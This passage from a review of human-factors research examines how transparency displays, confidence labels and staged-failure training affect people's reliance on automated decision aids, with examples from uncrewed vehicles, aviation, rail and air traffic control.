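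The number of studies could explain part of the disagreement. Suppose the true average benefit is 0.3 standard deviations, and results vary between studies with a standard deviation of 0.5. The average of ten studies would then have a margin of error of about ±0.36, so the range would often include zero. With 89 studies, the margin would be about ±0.11. Ten studies could therefore fail to show a dependable gain even if the true benefit is moderate.

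The syntheses may also have averaged the effects of different kinds of information. According to *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Sargent and colleagues counted raw data, confidence ratings and instructions about how an algorithm works, among other things, as transparency. If some of these help and others don't, the average depends on the mix. The size of the accuracy gain that Sargent and colleagues found is also unclear, because *Transparent systems, opaque results* describes it as large in one passage and small to medium in another.

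Sargent and colleagues found that transparency made people depend more on automation. This helps more when the automation is better. Suppose a display makes people accept 5 percentage points more of an aid's right advice, but also 5 points more of its wrong advice. If the aid is right 90 per cent of the time, their accuracy rises by 4 points (0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 5). If it is right half the time, their accuracy does not change. Averaging across experiments with different aids hides this difference.

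### Choosing between two vehicles

Shayne Loft and colleagues at the University of Western Australia have used a task much like the coastal search in a series of experiments. Students choose between two uncrewed vehicles by weighing how soon each would arrive, how easily others could detect it and how much fuel it would use. Each mission gives these considerations different weights, and conditions such as rain change the scores. An automated aid recommends one vehicle, but it sometimes leaves out a condition or miscalculates its effect.

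In the 2024 experiment, Tatasciore and colleagues gave 131 students 100 missions with each of two displays. The basic display showed only how much weight the aid gave each consideration. The detailed display also showed which vehicle the aid rated better on each consideration. Its bar graphs showed the conditions the aid had included and the amounts it had added or subtracted. The aid was right on 75 per cent of missions.

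| Measure | Basic display | Detailed display |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 86% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 72% | 73% |
| Correct choices, calculated from the rows above | 82.5% | 86.5% |
| Time to make a correct choice | 11.7 seconds | 10.7 seconds |

Almost all of the improvement came from students accepting correct advice more often. Over 100 missions, needless rejections fell from about 10.5 to 6.75, while wrong recommendations followed fell only from 7 to 6.75. The display would therefore help an organisation a lot if its main worry was operators rejecting good advice, but very little if it was operators acting on bad advice.

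Students also reported a slightly lower workload and slightly more trust with the detailed display. In 20 practice missions without the aid, they had chosen correctly about 83 per cent of the time, similar to their later accuracy with the aid and the basic display. The comparison is rough, because students were still learning during the practice missions. But it suggests that an aid of this quality may do little to improve people's choices unless they can see how it works.

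Gegoff and colleagues tested whether showing people more detail about an automated aid could make up for differences in its reliability. In the study, 193 people each completed 120 missions with an aid that was 65 or 90 per cent reliable. Everyone saw the aid's final scores, but only half saw the conditions behind them. People also had to say whether the aid's information was accurate, so accepting correct advice counted as a success only if they had also judged the information correctly.

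Among people shown less detail, those using the less reliable aid accepted its correct advice less often. More detail removed this difference. It also cut the average time for a correct decision from 18.0 to 13.5 seconds and slightly lowered reported workload. In this task, showing the calculation prevented the disuse that an unreliable aid would otherwise have caused.

Greater transparency did not prevent misuse of the reliable aid. People using this aid, which was right 90 per cent of the time, rejected about two-thirds of its wrong recommendations, whichever display they used. Among people shown more detail, those using the less reliable aid rejected 76 per cent. Gegoff and colleagues suggest that people check an aid's reasoning less closely when it has a good record. The evidence for this is fairly weak, because they did not track where people looked, and the overall effect of reliability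 on rejecting wrong advice was not significant. Each person with the reliable aid also saw at most 12 wrong recommendations.

Trust averaged 3.14 out of 5 for the more reliable aid and 2.30 for the less reliable one. The amount of detail made no difference to trust.

### Letting people ask for detail

People who ask for information may read it more carefully than people who get it automatically. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, tested this idea in two experiments, in which 73 and 88 students used an aid that was 80 per cent reliable. Students could ask for a more detailed display, and did so on 39 per cent of missions in the first experiment and 43 per cent in the second. Across both experiments, 33 students never asked for it and 16 always did.

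In the first experiment, students were more likely to ask for detail on missions they had rated as harder. But they asked for it about equally often whether a mistake would cost them a large or small part of their bonus. Being able to choose did not make students more accurate than having either display all the time, and in the first experiment they reported a higher workload when they had to choose.

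The result is weaker evidence against the idea than it seems. Even the fixed detailed display did not clearly improve students' overall ability to tell right advice from wrong, so there may have been little benefit for choice to add to. In the first experiment, the researchers mixed missions with and without detail and let students preview each one, which may have weakened the usual effect.

Tatasciore and colleagues pooled six of the group's experiments to see how these results fitted with earlier ones. On average, the detailed display made people faster and more accurate, lowered their workload and increased their trust. People accepted more correct advice but did not reject more wrong advice, and they became more inclined to agree with the aid. All six experiments tested novices on the same or a very similar task, so the pooled result is good evidence about that task but weaker evidence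 about control rooms.

The task may help explain why people caught no more errors. In the 2025 experiments, one in ten of the aid's correct recommendations also contained a mistake too small to change the answer. The researchers included these so that students could not simply reject every recommendation with a visible flaw. A student who spotted a missing condition therefore had to work out whether it mattered. Accepting a recommendation took less work, because the graphs already contained a complete argument for it.

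A persuasive display can make judgement worse. Tatasciore and colleagues cite an experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues in which more transparency led people to accept more wrong advice and made them worse at telling it from right advice. In earlier experiments, the group's detailed displays also did not protect people from the effects of time pressure or additional tasks.

### Confidence figures

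About half the students in the 2024 experiment also saw a label showing whether the aid was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. Tatasciore and colleagues explained that these meant 90 and 60 per cent. The labels were perfectly calibrated, since the aid was right exactly that often, and each appeared on half the missions.

The confidence labels made no overall difference to accuracy, speed, workload or trust, but students did use them. When the aid was somewhat confident, they rejected 74 per cent of its wrong advice, compared with 64 per cent when it was highly confident. But they also accepted less of its right advice, 87 per cent compared with 91. In signal detection terms, the labels changed the students' criterion for accepting advice but did not improve d′, their ability to tell right advice from wrong.

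Even a student who used the confidence labels well might have gained little. A student who accepted all the highly confident advice and made the other choices alone, with the 83 per cent accuracy of the practice missions, would have been right on about 86.5 per cent of missions. Students without labels were right on about 84 per cent, averaged over the two displays. A confidence figure is most useful when it identifies cases where the person is clearly better or clearly worse than the machine.

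In an earlier experiment on aircraft icing by McGuirl and Sarter, a decision aid was right 89 per cent of the time when its confidence was high, but only 25 per cent when it was low. Pilots who saw its current confidence followed wrong advice less often than pilots who knew only its overall reliability. Some reported always rejecting low-confidence advice, which worked well because most of that advice was wrong. The same strategy would have failed in the vehicle task, where advice with the lower label was still right more often than not.

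A confidence display can also be too coarse or too narrow to help. In the second experiment in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, 56 students steered a simulated ship to avoid another vessel, with an aid that recommended which way to turn. Half saw a confidence figure with each recommendation. The figures rose and fell with the aid's accuracy, but over a narrower range.

| Difficulty of the encounter | Confidence shown | Turn recommendations that were right |
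|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75–80% | 100% |
| Moderate | 70–74% | 73% |
| Hard | 65–69% | 59% |

Students followed 75 per cent of the recommendations with the figures and 72 per cent without them, a difference that could be due to chance. The figures did not make their steering safer or increase their trust. A student could reasonably have treated 67 and 77 per cent as much the same, though advice marked 67 per cent was wrong four times in ten and advice marked 77 per cent was never wrong. The experiment therefore does not show that students would have ignored figures that differed more between reliable and unreliable advice.

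### Explaining the automation beforehand

The same paper's first experiment tested an explanation that 72 students read before they started. Under the collision rules they had learned, a ship in their position should normally turn right and pass behind the other one. The aid sometimes recommended turning left because that would be safer or more efficient. The instructions told students that the aid took the rules into account, so they could infer that there was a reason for recommending a left turn.

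Students followed 61 per cent of correct recommendations to turn left, compared with 48 per cent in an earlier study whose instructions lacked this explanation. They also followed less of the aid's wrong advice (68 per cent compared with 85), which suggests that they were not simply more obedient. If the explanation caused these differences, adding that one sentence would be a very easy improvement.

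But the experiment had no control group, and the researchers had also changed the algorithm since the earlier study, so the explanation may not have caused the increase in compliance. Another passage in the paper puts compliance with left-turn advice in the earlier study at 63 per cent, perhaps because it counts different cases, and compared with that figure, compliance did not increase. The paper also gives conflicting accounts of whether the students steered more safely than those in the earlier study.

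A warning about weaknesses, by contrast, is meant to make people more selective. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, showed 418 adults in the UK 15 predictions by an AI model that judged whether skin lesions were cancerous. Each prediction came with a melanoma score, a map of the parts of the image that had most influenced it, and a score for how closely the image resembled those used in training. Participants then rated how much they trusted the prediction and how accurate they thought it was.

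Before rating the model's predictions, four groups saw either no example predictions, only confident ones, only unconfident ones, or one of each. A fifth group saw one of each and also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the prediction, even though the lesion was the same. Only this disclosure reliably affected how closely people's ratings of individual predictions matched the model's performance.

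Which 15 predictions people saw explained much more of the variation than anything they had learned beforehand. People's calibration did not improve steadily as they worked through the cases, and they had trouble separating trust in a prediction from its likely accuracy. Ventura and colleagues measured ratings, so we can't tell from this result whether the disclosure would change anyone's decision to see a doctor.

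A smaller experiment found no benefit from a much more specific warning. In *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation*, Stites, Matzen and colleagues (2026) had 24 employees of Sandia National Laboratories watch a simulated algorithm identify the letters S and H. In some blocks the algorithm was much better at one letter, for example 80 per cent accurate for S and 40 per cent for H. Half the participants knew in advance which letter it did better on.

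Errors on the weaker letter should have surprised these people less. Yet their brain responses to the algorithm's errors and their trust ratings were no different from those of people without the warning. Stites and colleagues conclude that people develop trust mainly by watching how a system performs. With about 12 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Participants could also learn easily from experience, since they saw 160 answers in each block and could check every one immediately. A warning may matter more where failures are rare or hard to see, as they were for the 737 MAX pilots.

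### From single components to whole procedures

Students in these experiments judged one recommendation at a time. Skraaning and Jamieson (2021) tested transparency in a nuclear control room, where operators supervise many processes at once and may have to intervene in any of them. Showing operators what the automation was doing had benefits when it controlled individual plant components, but not when it executed whole procedures.

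One explanation is that the two kinds of transparency change the work to different extents. A display next to a valve can show what its controller is doing without changing the crew's jobs. A display for automated procedures can also change who carries out each step, who watches it and what the crew need to tell one another. Tatasciore and colleagues draw this lesson from the nuclear experiments, warning that transparency across a whole work system may have unexpected effects. The results of an experiment on one aid are therefore an uncertain guide to the effects of redesigning a control room.

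### Twenty-four Army aviators

The strongest recent argument against showing operators more comes from the US Army. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026) tested 24 aviators, who averaged almost 2,600 flight hours, on the same four simultaneous tasks that Ranes and colleagues used. The adaptive automation used a model of the tasks' demands to determine when to take over a task or return one to the aviator.

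Each aviator completed four ten-minute sessions, one for each combination of two displays and two kinds of handover. The transparent display had an extra panel showing the estimated workload and the thresholds at which the automation would act. The opaque display showed only the switches for each task. In voluntary handovers, a switch changed colour to suggest a handover, and the aviator decided whether to make it. In forced handovers, the automation took and returned tasks by itself, and the aviator could not overrule it.

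Vogl and colleagues conclude that transparency raised workload and reduced situation awareness, while voluntary handovers improved awareness and trust calibration. They recommend opaque displays with voluntary handovers as the default for Army aircraft, with more information available on demand. The study's average scores only partly support these conclusions.

| Measure | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
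|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workload rating, out of 100 | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |
| Multitasking efficiency (higher is better) | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Comprehension, from 0 to 1 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Projection, from 0 to 1 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Share of gaze on the fuel task while automated | 18% | 12% | 33% | 14% |

The aviators did not rate their workload as higher with the transparent display. The reported increase in workload comes from a statistical test that combined ten measures, and such a test can show that two conditions differ but not which was harder. Multitasking efficiency contributed most to the difference. Vogl and colleagues say that the transparent display made it worse, but by their own scoring rules the averages show that it was better. Scores on the warning-light monitoring task were also better with the transparent display. Unless the signs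 in the published figures are wrong, the experiment does not show that transparency increased workload.

Comprehension did fall with the panel, but mostly when handovers were forced. With voluntary handovers the difference was 0.03. Projection, the ability to anticipate what would happen next, was better with the panel, again contrary to the written conclusion. However, the projection questions included how many seconds remained until the next request for a workload rating, and estimating that is quite different from foreseeing a problem in flight.

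The evidence for voluntary handovers is stronger. They were associated with better comprehension under both displays and better performance on the communications task. Some of the gain in comprehension may come from a question about which tasks had been automated in the previous round, which would be easier to remember for people who had made the handovers themselves. Awareness also did not improve in every respect, since aviators were slightly worse at reporting the immediate state of the tasks when handovers were voluntary.

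The claim about calibration rests mainly on where the aviators looked. They spent less time watching an automated task when they had agreed to hand it over, but after correction for multiple tests this difference was significant only for the fuel task. Their trust ratings did not differ. Vogl and colleagues interpret less watching as better-calibrated trust, but they kept the automation's reliability constant, so the experiment cannot show whether trust would have followed a change in reliability. Looking less at a task that automation performs at about 80 per cent could equally indicate complacency.

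### When more information competes with the task

Information is most likely to help when it replaces work the operator would otherwise have to do. The bar graphs in the vehicle experiments spared the students some arithmetic, which probably explains why they decided faster even though they had more to look at. Gegoff and colleagues also point out that their display used symbols and graphs, while many others had used text, which takes longer to read.

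The Army panel, by contrast, explained why the automation would take over a task, which an aviator did not need to know to tune a radio or balance the fuel. Every glance at the panel took time from four tasks that kept changing. It is therefore plausible that the panel raised workload, although the published averages do not support that conclusion.

Checking advice is worthwhile only when the benefit outweighs the attention it takes, so the same display can be worthwhile in one job and harmful in another. Suppose reading an explanation takes 2 seconds and saves an operator 3 seconds of calculation. It is then worth showing every time. If another operator never does that calculation, reading the explanations for 100 recommendations takes 200 seconds and saves no time. If doing so helps that operator catch one more error, it is worthwhile only if the error would do more harm than neglecting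 other tasks for 200 seconds.

Vogl and colleagues recommend giving people the information on demand, but their experiment did not include such a display. The Australian students who could ask for detail were no more accurate than those who always had it. An operator who is too busy to read an explanation may also fail to notice that they need one.

It is unclear how far the Army study's results depend on this particular panel. The panel also let aviators adjust how the automation made its decisions, so it gave them more to do as well as more to read. The forced handovers likewise removed both the aviators' consent and their access to the switches. The 24 participants had only ten minutes in each condition to learn which parts of the display they could ignore, and few of them were in mid-career. To separate these effects, researchers would need to test the panel without its controls, give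 aviators several days of practice, and vary the automation's reliability to compare how much people watched it with how often it was wrong.

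## Training people to rely on automation appropriately

Training can explain the automation before work begins, whereas a display has to compete with the operator's other tasks for attention. Slides from the National Academies (2021) describe training as transparency offered in advance, covering how the automation works and how and under what conditions it could fail. Explanation alone is not enough, because operators also need to maintain their skill at doing the task by hand and practise taking over from the automation.

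### Four aims and how to test them

| Aim of training | Problem it addresses | Sign that it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Know how the automation works | Normal behaviour, such as a mode change, takes the operator by surprise | Trainees can predict what the automation will do in cases they have not seen |
| Know where it fails | Operators accept wrong output or reject right output | Trainees catch more staged errors without rejecting more correct output |
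| Keep manual skill | Operators control the process clumsily once the automation stops | Trainees perform well with the automation switched off |
| Practise the takeover | Operators act too late, or before they understand the situation | Trainees reach a safe state in time after a failure they did not expect |

Each training aim needs its own test, because someone can pass one and fail another. For example, *Simulated Extreme Experiential Training for Engaging Automation* (Miller, 2022) cites evidence that drivers unfamiliar with antilock brakes sometimes defeated the system when its behaviour surprised them. The brakes were working properly, so these drivers needed to know what normal operation felt like, and practice with brake failures would not have helped them.

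### Hearing about failures and experiencing them

Most of the evidence on staged failures comes from several experiments at the Berlin Institute of Technology that used a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When a part such as a valve breaks, an automated aid raises an alarm and suggests a diagnosis. Before ordering a repair, operators can check the diagnosis by clicking to display tank levels and gas flows. They also have two smaller tasks.

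In 2008, Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey used the simulation to compare two kinds of training, with 24 participants. One group only heard that the aid could fail, while the other experienced wrong diagnoses during training. The second group checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, though still not completely. About five participants followed a wrong diagnosis in the test, and they tended to check less than the others. With so few errors, the experiment could hardly show whether the training had made them rarer.

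The Berlin researchers also noticed that wrong diagnoses in training did not make people look at the system more often when the aid reported no fault. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, therefore simulated a different failure, in which the aid missed a fault. They told all 24 engineering students that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. For half the students, the aid also missed two of the ten faults during training.

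The test lasted 100 minutes and included 14 faults. The aid missed the tenth and thirteenth, and gave a wrong diagnosis for the fourteenth.

| Measure | Warning only | Warning plus missed faults in training |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for information per minute while the aid was silent | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Students who overlooked the first fault the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Students who overlooked the second fault the aid missed | 22% | 18% |

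The percentages come from only about ten people in each group, but the difference at the first missed fault is too large to put down to chance. By the second, the students who had received only a warning had almost caught up, because experiencing one failure had taught them what the warning had not. In a real control room, that first failure could lead to an accident, so it is much better for people to experience it in a simulator.

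Experience may work better than a warning because it makes checking worthwhile. Someone who has only been warned can check a reliable aid many times, find nothing and conclude that checking is a waste of effort. Someone who experiences a failure finds a fault with at least one check and learns what to look for. But the experiment did not test this explanation. The students who experienced missed faults also had two chances to practise finding a fault without help, so they may have become more skilled rather than more wary.

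The benefit did not extend to rejecting the wrong diagnosis. About 74 per cent of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. Those who rejected it had looked at 89 per cent of the relevant readings during the first nine faults, compared with 49 per cent for those who followed it. Bahner and colleagues conclude that training needs to include failures of each of the automation's functions.

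### Later tests of failure training

In 2012, Manzey and colleagues published a larger experiment with the same simulation and 88 engineering students. Half received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session, and all received one at the end, after 5 or 20 correct diagnoses. Only 2 of the 44 students who had already experienced a wrong diagnosis followed the final one, compared with 9 of the other 44. This is the best evidence that experiencing failures reduces errors as well as increasing checking.

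Among the students with the longer sessions, an early failure sharply lowered trust in the aid. Trust recovered slowly as the aid worked properly, but the students who had experienced the failure kept checking about 97 per cent of the necessary readings, compared with 92 per cent among the others. A supervisor who saw only their rising trust ratings might have wrongly concluded that they needed retraining.

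Checking did not always help. Of the 11 students who followed the final wrong diagnosis, 5 had looked at every reading they needed. When the researchers stopped the simulation and asked what the readings had shown, 4 of these 5 could not answer correctly. A trainer who records only which screens people open would therefore miss some inattentive checking.

In an experiment published in 2016, Jürgen Sauer, Alain Chavaillaz and David Wastell trained 45 participants for three and a half hours with an aid that was fully reliable, missed faults or misdiagnosed them. They tested the participants a week later. Those who had trained with the aid that missed faults were very likely to accept a wrong diagnosis in the test, which again suggests that people learn about the particular failure they experience. Differences in trust between the groups disappeared during the test.

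Training can make errors rarer without eliminating them, so these results need not conflict with *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. That review concludes that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice without adequately considering other evidence. The 2012 experiment, published after the review, is consistent with training having this limited effect.

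A bigger concern is that the automation in these experiments may have failed far more often than real automation does. In Bahner and colleagues' study, the aid failed on 2 of the 10 faults in training and 3 of the 14 in the test. People who have learned to expect frequent failures might reject good output or spend too much time checking it. The experiments measured how often people accepted wrong output but not how often they rejected correct output, so they do not show whether training improved reliance overall.

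### Changing trust with words

Staging failures takes time and equipment, so a few well-chosen words would be more convenient if they worked as well. Clare, Cummings and Repenning (2015) tested this in *Influencing Trust for Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, with 48 people who supervised a simulated team of vehicles searching for hostile targets. A computer scheduled the vehicles' tasks, but the researchers deliberately made it imperfect so that people would need to intervene.

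*In search of the optimum level of trust between human and machine* (The Psychologist, 2015) describes a study in which three groups were trained to use an automated scheduler. During training, one group read favourable comments from earlier users, one read unfavourable comments and one read none. The favourable comments raised trust and the unfavourable ones lowered it, but overall performance did not differ significantly between the groups. Among people who often played computer games, however, those who read unfavourable comments performed 10 per cent better than those who read favourable ones. Gamers in the other two groups trusted the scheduler too much at first and took a long time to adjust.

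The result for gamers is uncertain because the three groups averaged 16 people each, and only some of them were gamers. The unfavourable comments also suited the scheduler, which was poor. With a better scheduler, the same comments might have led people to reject good plans. Before using this method, a trainer should therefore find out how much each trainee trusts the automation and how good the automation is.

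*Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), from the University of Western Australia, tested feedback that responded to people's trust during the task. Participants accepted or rejected automated advice about uncrewed vehicles. If their trust was inappropriate, they received a message to take their time and check the display carefully. This feedback did not make their use of the advice more accurate, either alone or combined with a more transparent display. Greater transparency improved accuracy and made decisions faster.

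The message may have failed because it told people to check but did not help them recognise an error. In signal detection terms, it could change their criterion without improving their sensitivity (d′). A staged failure can also teach people what an error looks like, but the experiment did not compare feedback with staged failures.

### Simulator training for drivers

Driver training has to reach millions of people who may never visit a training centre. Much of the research concerns conditional automation, which lets drivers do other things but gives them limited time to take over when it reaches its limits. *Take-Over Intention during Conditionally Automated Driving in China* cites simulator experiments by Payre in which training improved ordinary drivers' ability to resume manual control.

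*Light Virtual Reality systems for the training of conditionally automated vehicle drivers* compared training with a virtual reality headset to training with a user manual or a fixed simulator. People preferred the headset. The type of training affected how well they took over control during a later drive in a more realistic simulator, which is evidence that training in one simulator can influence behaviour in another.

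In *On-Road Evaluation of Autonomous Driving Training*, Sportillo, Paljic and Ojeda (2019) tested drivers on the road in a real car, with a hidden person playing the part of the automation. Their results suggest that training in virtual or augmented reality can improve drivers' knowledge and help them react faster when the car asks them to take over.

A driver who reacts faster to a takeover request may still miss a failure that comes without one, or may react quickly but do the wrong thing. *PADA-AD Test* (Schömig, Wiedemann and colleagues, 2022) describes a more demanding measure, a simulator test with 12 situations on a three-lane motorway. In each situation, the driver has to understand the surrounding traffic to choose the right action. The test covers perception, awareness, decision and action, so it could show which part of a takeover still needs practice.

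Miller proposes training drivers on edge cases, which are rare situations at or beyond the limits of the automation. One group would train only in routine conditions, while another would also encounter fog, ice, unexpected obstacles, false alarms and hazards that the automation misses. About a month later, both groups would drive through familiar situations and new but similar ones, to test whether they remember the training and can apply it to situations they have not rehearsed. The proposal contains hypotheses but no results, so the evidence from driving research supports training for takeover requests but not yet for edge cases.

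*A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* warns that education may not be enough to keep drivers attentive. Some drivers put objects on the steering wheel to fool the sensor that checks whether they are holding it. They may understand the system well, so teaching them more about how it works would not solve the problem.

### Manual flying rules and guidance

Since March 2019, US rules have required airlines to train pilots in simulators to fly by hand. The training covers flight at low speed, instrument departures and arrivals, and the loss of reliable airspeed readings, which the crew of Air France 447 faced.

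Much of the official material on everyday practice is guidance that airlines do not have to follow. The Federal Aviation Administration's 2013 safety alert on manual flight operations encouraged airlines to give pilots opportunities to fly by hand, for example when workload was low. A second alert in 2017 urged them to adopt training and policies that maintain proficiency. The agency's 2022 advisory circular 120-123 covers manual flying together with monitoring and managing automated systems. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency also recommended manual practice in a 2013 bulletin.

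US airline pilots must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. This rule ensures some recent practice but does not set how much of each flight they should fly by hand, so a pilot could meet it while using the autopilot for almost everything between take-off and landing.

Regular practice appears to help pilots maintain their manual flying skills. In a 2016 simulator study of 126 airline pilots by Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann, long-haul pilots, who make fewer landings, flew a manual approach less accurately than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying experience did. The study compared existing groups of pilots, so other differences between them could have contributed to the result.

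In Casner and colleagues' 2014 experiment, pilots had more trouble keeping track of their position and recognising instrument failures than controlling the aircraft by hand. Hand-flying a familiar approach with the map display on would not exercise those weaker skills. Surgeons may face a similar problem. *The digital scalpel*, a commentary on AI in surgery, argues that training must preserve basic operating skills, but it does not test how to do so.

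### A plan for one controller

Suppose an air traffic controller has worked for years with alerts that identify conflicts but leave the controller to solve them. The control centre then introduces a tool that detects each conflict, chooses a turn and sends it to the cockpit unless the controller cancels it in time. The controller used to practise solving conflicts every day, but will now lose that practice unless the centre schedules it.

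The controller first learns what data the tool uses, what it ignores and how it chooses between turns. An instructor then shows the controller 20 traffic situations and asks what the tool will do in each. Wrong predictions reveal gaps in understanding that the controller may not be aware of.

Six simulator sessions follow, with ten conflicts in each. The tool handles 44 of the 60 conflicts correctly, and instructors stage four examples of each of these failures:

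- the tool does not detect the conflict
- it chooses a turn that brings the aircraft too close to a third one
- it sends a sound instruction, but the pilot does not follow it
- it stops working in heavy traffic

Six of the tool's correct turns look strange but are better than the obvious solution, so the controller cannot do well just by cancelling every unusual turn. The instructors also explain that failures will be much rarer in real traffic than in these sessions, where they occur in about a quarter of conflicts.

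In some exercises, the controller chooses a solution before seeing the tool's. *Adjust for Trust* (2025), a study of AI advice, uses this method and measures over-reliance and under-reliance only in cases where the person's first answer differs from the AI's. In air traffic control, several turns may be safe, so instructors would count a turn proposed by the tool as wrong only if it caused a problem. They would also ask what the controller had noticed, to find out whether the controller was checking without paying attention.

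The controller next spends two weeks using the tool on real traffic in a mode that only proposes turns. The controller learns how well the tool performs while still making each decision. Once the tool starts sending turns itself, the controller solves conflicts by hand for half an hour a week in quiet traffic. The controller also takes a refresher in the simulator after one month and then every three months, with failures at unpredictable times and one exercise without the tool.

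One refresher cannot measure the controller's ability precisely. If a controller catches 7 of 10 staged failures, the 95 per cent confidence interval for their detection rate runs from about 40 to 89 per cent. If they catch 28 of 40, it runs from about 55 to 82 per cent. The centre should therefore combine results from several sessions before deciding that a controller's performance has changed, although a dangerous mistake would justify more practice straight away.

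The numbers and intervals in this plan are illustrative, and support for its parts varies.

| Part of the plan | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Predicting the tool's actions | Indirect. Sarter and Woods's questions exposed gaps in pilots' knowledge but did not test a way to close them |
| Staging missed conflicts and bad turns | Experiments with similar failures, mostly on students in a simulated process plant |
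| Staging ignored instructions | No direct test |
| Practising takeovers when the tool stops | Experiments with drivers, not controllers |
| Including strange but correct turns | No direct test |
| Using the tool to propose turns first | Indirect, from research on how trust forms |
| Solving conflicts by hand every week | Indirect, from comparisons between airline pilots |
| Refreshers after one month and every three months | No evidence for these particular intervals |

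### Failures that training cannot cover

Gouraud and colleagues note that people tend to underestimate the chance of error in systems that fail once in 10 million hours. A controller who worked 1,500 hours a year for 30 years would have less than a 0.5 per cent chance of encountering such a failure, so almost all of that controller's experience of such failures would have to come from training.

Bainbridge pointed out that simulators cannot reproduce unknown faults and concluded that training should teach general strategies rather than specific responses. An air traffic controller could practise making the traffic safe before finding the cause of a failure, for example by increasing the space between aircraft and asking neighbouring sectors to hold flights back. These steps would help with many failures, including some that nobody had predicted.

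The effects of training may also fade. In an experiment on judging ships' movements, trainers first required people to gather plenty of evidence and use a machine learning aid. Once people could choose, they gathered less evidence and used the aid less often than in training, though they still did better than without it. None of the experiments on staged failures followed people through months of nearly faultless automation, which is when good checking habits are hardest to keep.

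Software updates can make training obsolete. If an update makes the conflict tool account for storms it used to ignore, a controller who doesn't know this may cancel good turns. If an update changes how the tool chooses between turns, the controller's predictions become unreliable even if the tool performs better. Before each update, the centre would need to repeat the prediction exercise for the affected situations and revise the staged failures. If the supplier changes the tool every month, refreshers every three months will be too infrequent, so the centre would have to train more often or accept fewer updates.

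## Trust between people who work with automation

An air traffic controller who has learned when to override a conflict-resolution tool still depends on other people who use it. The controller in the next sector may accept every turn the tool proposes, and the pilots may not know whether a person or a computer chose the turn they are flying. *Same Team Label, Different Evidence* (2026), an audit of research on teams of people and AI, recommends that studies specify whether they measure trust in the AI, between the people, in the mixed team or in the organisation. These can differ, since a controller may trust the tool completely but distrust the managers who cut staff when they bought it.

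### What carries over from trust between people

People judge a colleague's ability, integrity and benevolence. Lee and See match these to the performance, process and purpose of automation. The match is loose, as comparing a new controller with a new conflict tool shows.

| Trust in the new controller | Trust in the new tool | What does not carry over |
|---|---|---|
| Ability: solves conflicts well | Performance: has a good record | Someone who handles hard traffic can usually handle easy traffic, but a tool may fail on a case that looks easy |
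| Integrity: keeps to principles that colleagues accept | Process: uses a method that suits the traffic | A person can promise to do something and feel bound by it |
| Benevolence: wants to help | Purpose: does what its designers intended | The tool has no wishes, and its designers may have cared more about fuel than about the controller's workload |

Colleagues learn about each other's intentions by seeing who helps when it is inconvenient. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review of research for the US Air Force, describes "strain tests", in which one team member gives up time or resources to help another. Passing such a test strengthens trust. A tool can also take over work at a busy moment, but it doesn't give up anything to help.

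A colleague can also return trust. Economists study this with the trust game, in which one player sends money to another, the experimenter multiplies it, and the receiver decides how much to send back. *When does competence matter* (Zheng et al., 2023) reports four experiments on competence and character that use a version of this game. Zheng and colleagues point out that trust researchers usually treat competence as the main source of trust, while social psychologists usually find that character matters more. Findings that depend on character may not apply to a conflict tool, because it has no character to judge.

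Of the expectations people have of human teammates, responsibility carries over least to automation. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), people played a cooperation game with teammates described as either human or AI. They rated both as similarly fair and trustworthy, but they saw the AI more as a tool than a teammate, and most would not have blamed it for failures. If nobody blames the machine, the blame may fall on whoever was supervising it. Dutch train drivers raised this problem after trying automatic driving in a simulator. They would still be answerable for the train, so they wanted the display to show what the automation was about to do, such as when it would start braking.

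A colleague can also explain a decision in terms that suit the listener. The National Academies cite research showing that people expect an explanation to take account of what they already believe. Current AI systems can adapt their explanations in conversation, but a fluent explanation may not match the calculation that produced the advice. A humanlike manner may also make some people trust a system less. In interviews with military personnel and civilians (described in the section on submariners below), interviewees were more mistrustful of technology that blurred the line between people and machines, such as a navigation device that speaks its directions.

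### Actions that colleagues cannot see

Automation can hide one person's work from another. In Air France 447's cockpit, each pilot had a small sidestick, and moving one did not move the other. Investigators noted that neither pilot could easily observe the other's inputs. Less than a minute before the recordings ended, the pilot at the controls said that they had been holding the nose up for some time. Linked control columns would have let the other pilot see and feel this from the start.

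In *Trust in Human Supervisory Control Domains*, Ashleigh (2002) studied trust and performance in teams running a simulated energy network. Team members sat either together or apart and used one of two types of display. Both the seating arrangement and the type of display were linked to how much members trusted each other and how well they performed. Ashleigh recommends continuous visible feedback between colleagues, as well as between people and the system. A shared screen that shows who entered each instruction would be one way to provide it.

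### Different pictures and unclear authority

A Dutch simulation gives a detailed example of how automating one job can disrupt others. Dressler, Holmgren and colleagues (2026), in *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report*, describe seven days of tests with 26 railway staff for a European research programme. Automation drove the trains while the drivers supervised. This also changed the work of the traffic controllers, who set routes, and the network controllers, who reschedule trains over a wider area, although neither job was automated.

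When a train is slightly late today, a traffic controller changes when the system sets its route but not the official timetable. The automated trains followed the planned times, so the network controllers had to change the plan itself. Staff also discovered that the trains' plan was timed in seconds, while traffic control worked in minutes. Two people could therefore agree that a train was due at 10:02 but expect it at times almost a minute apart.

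The participants rated their workload from 1 to 7 after each session.

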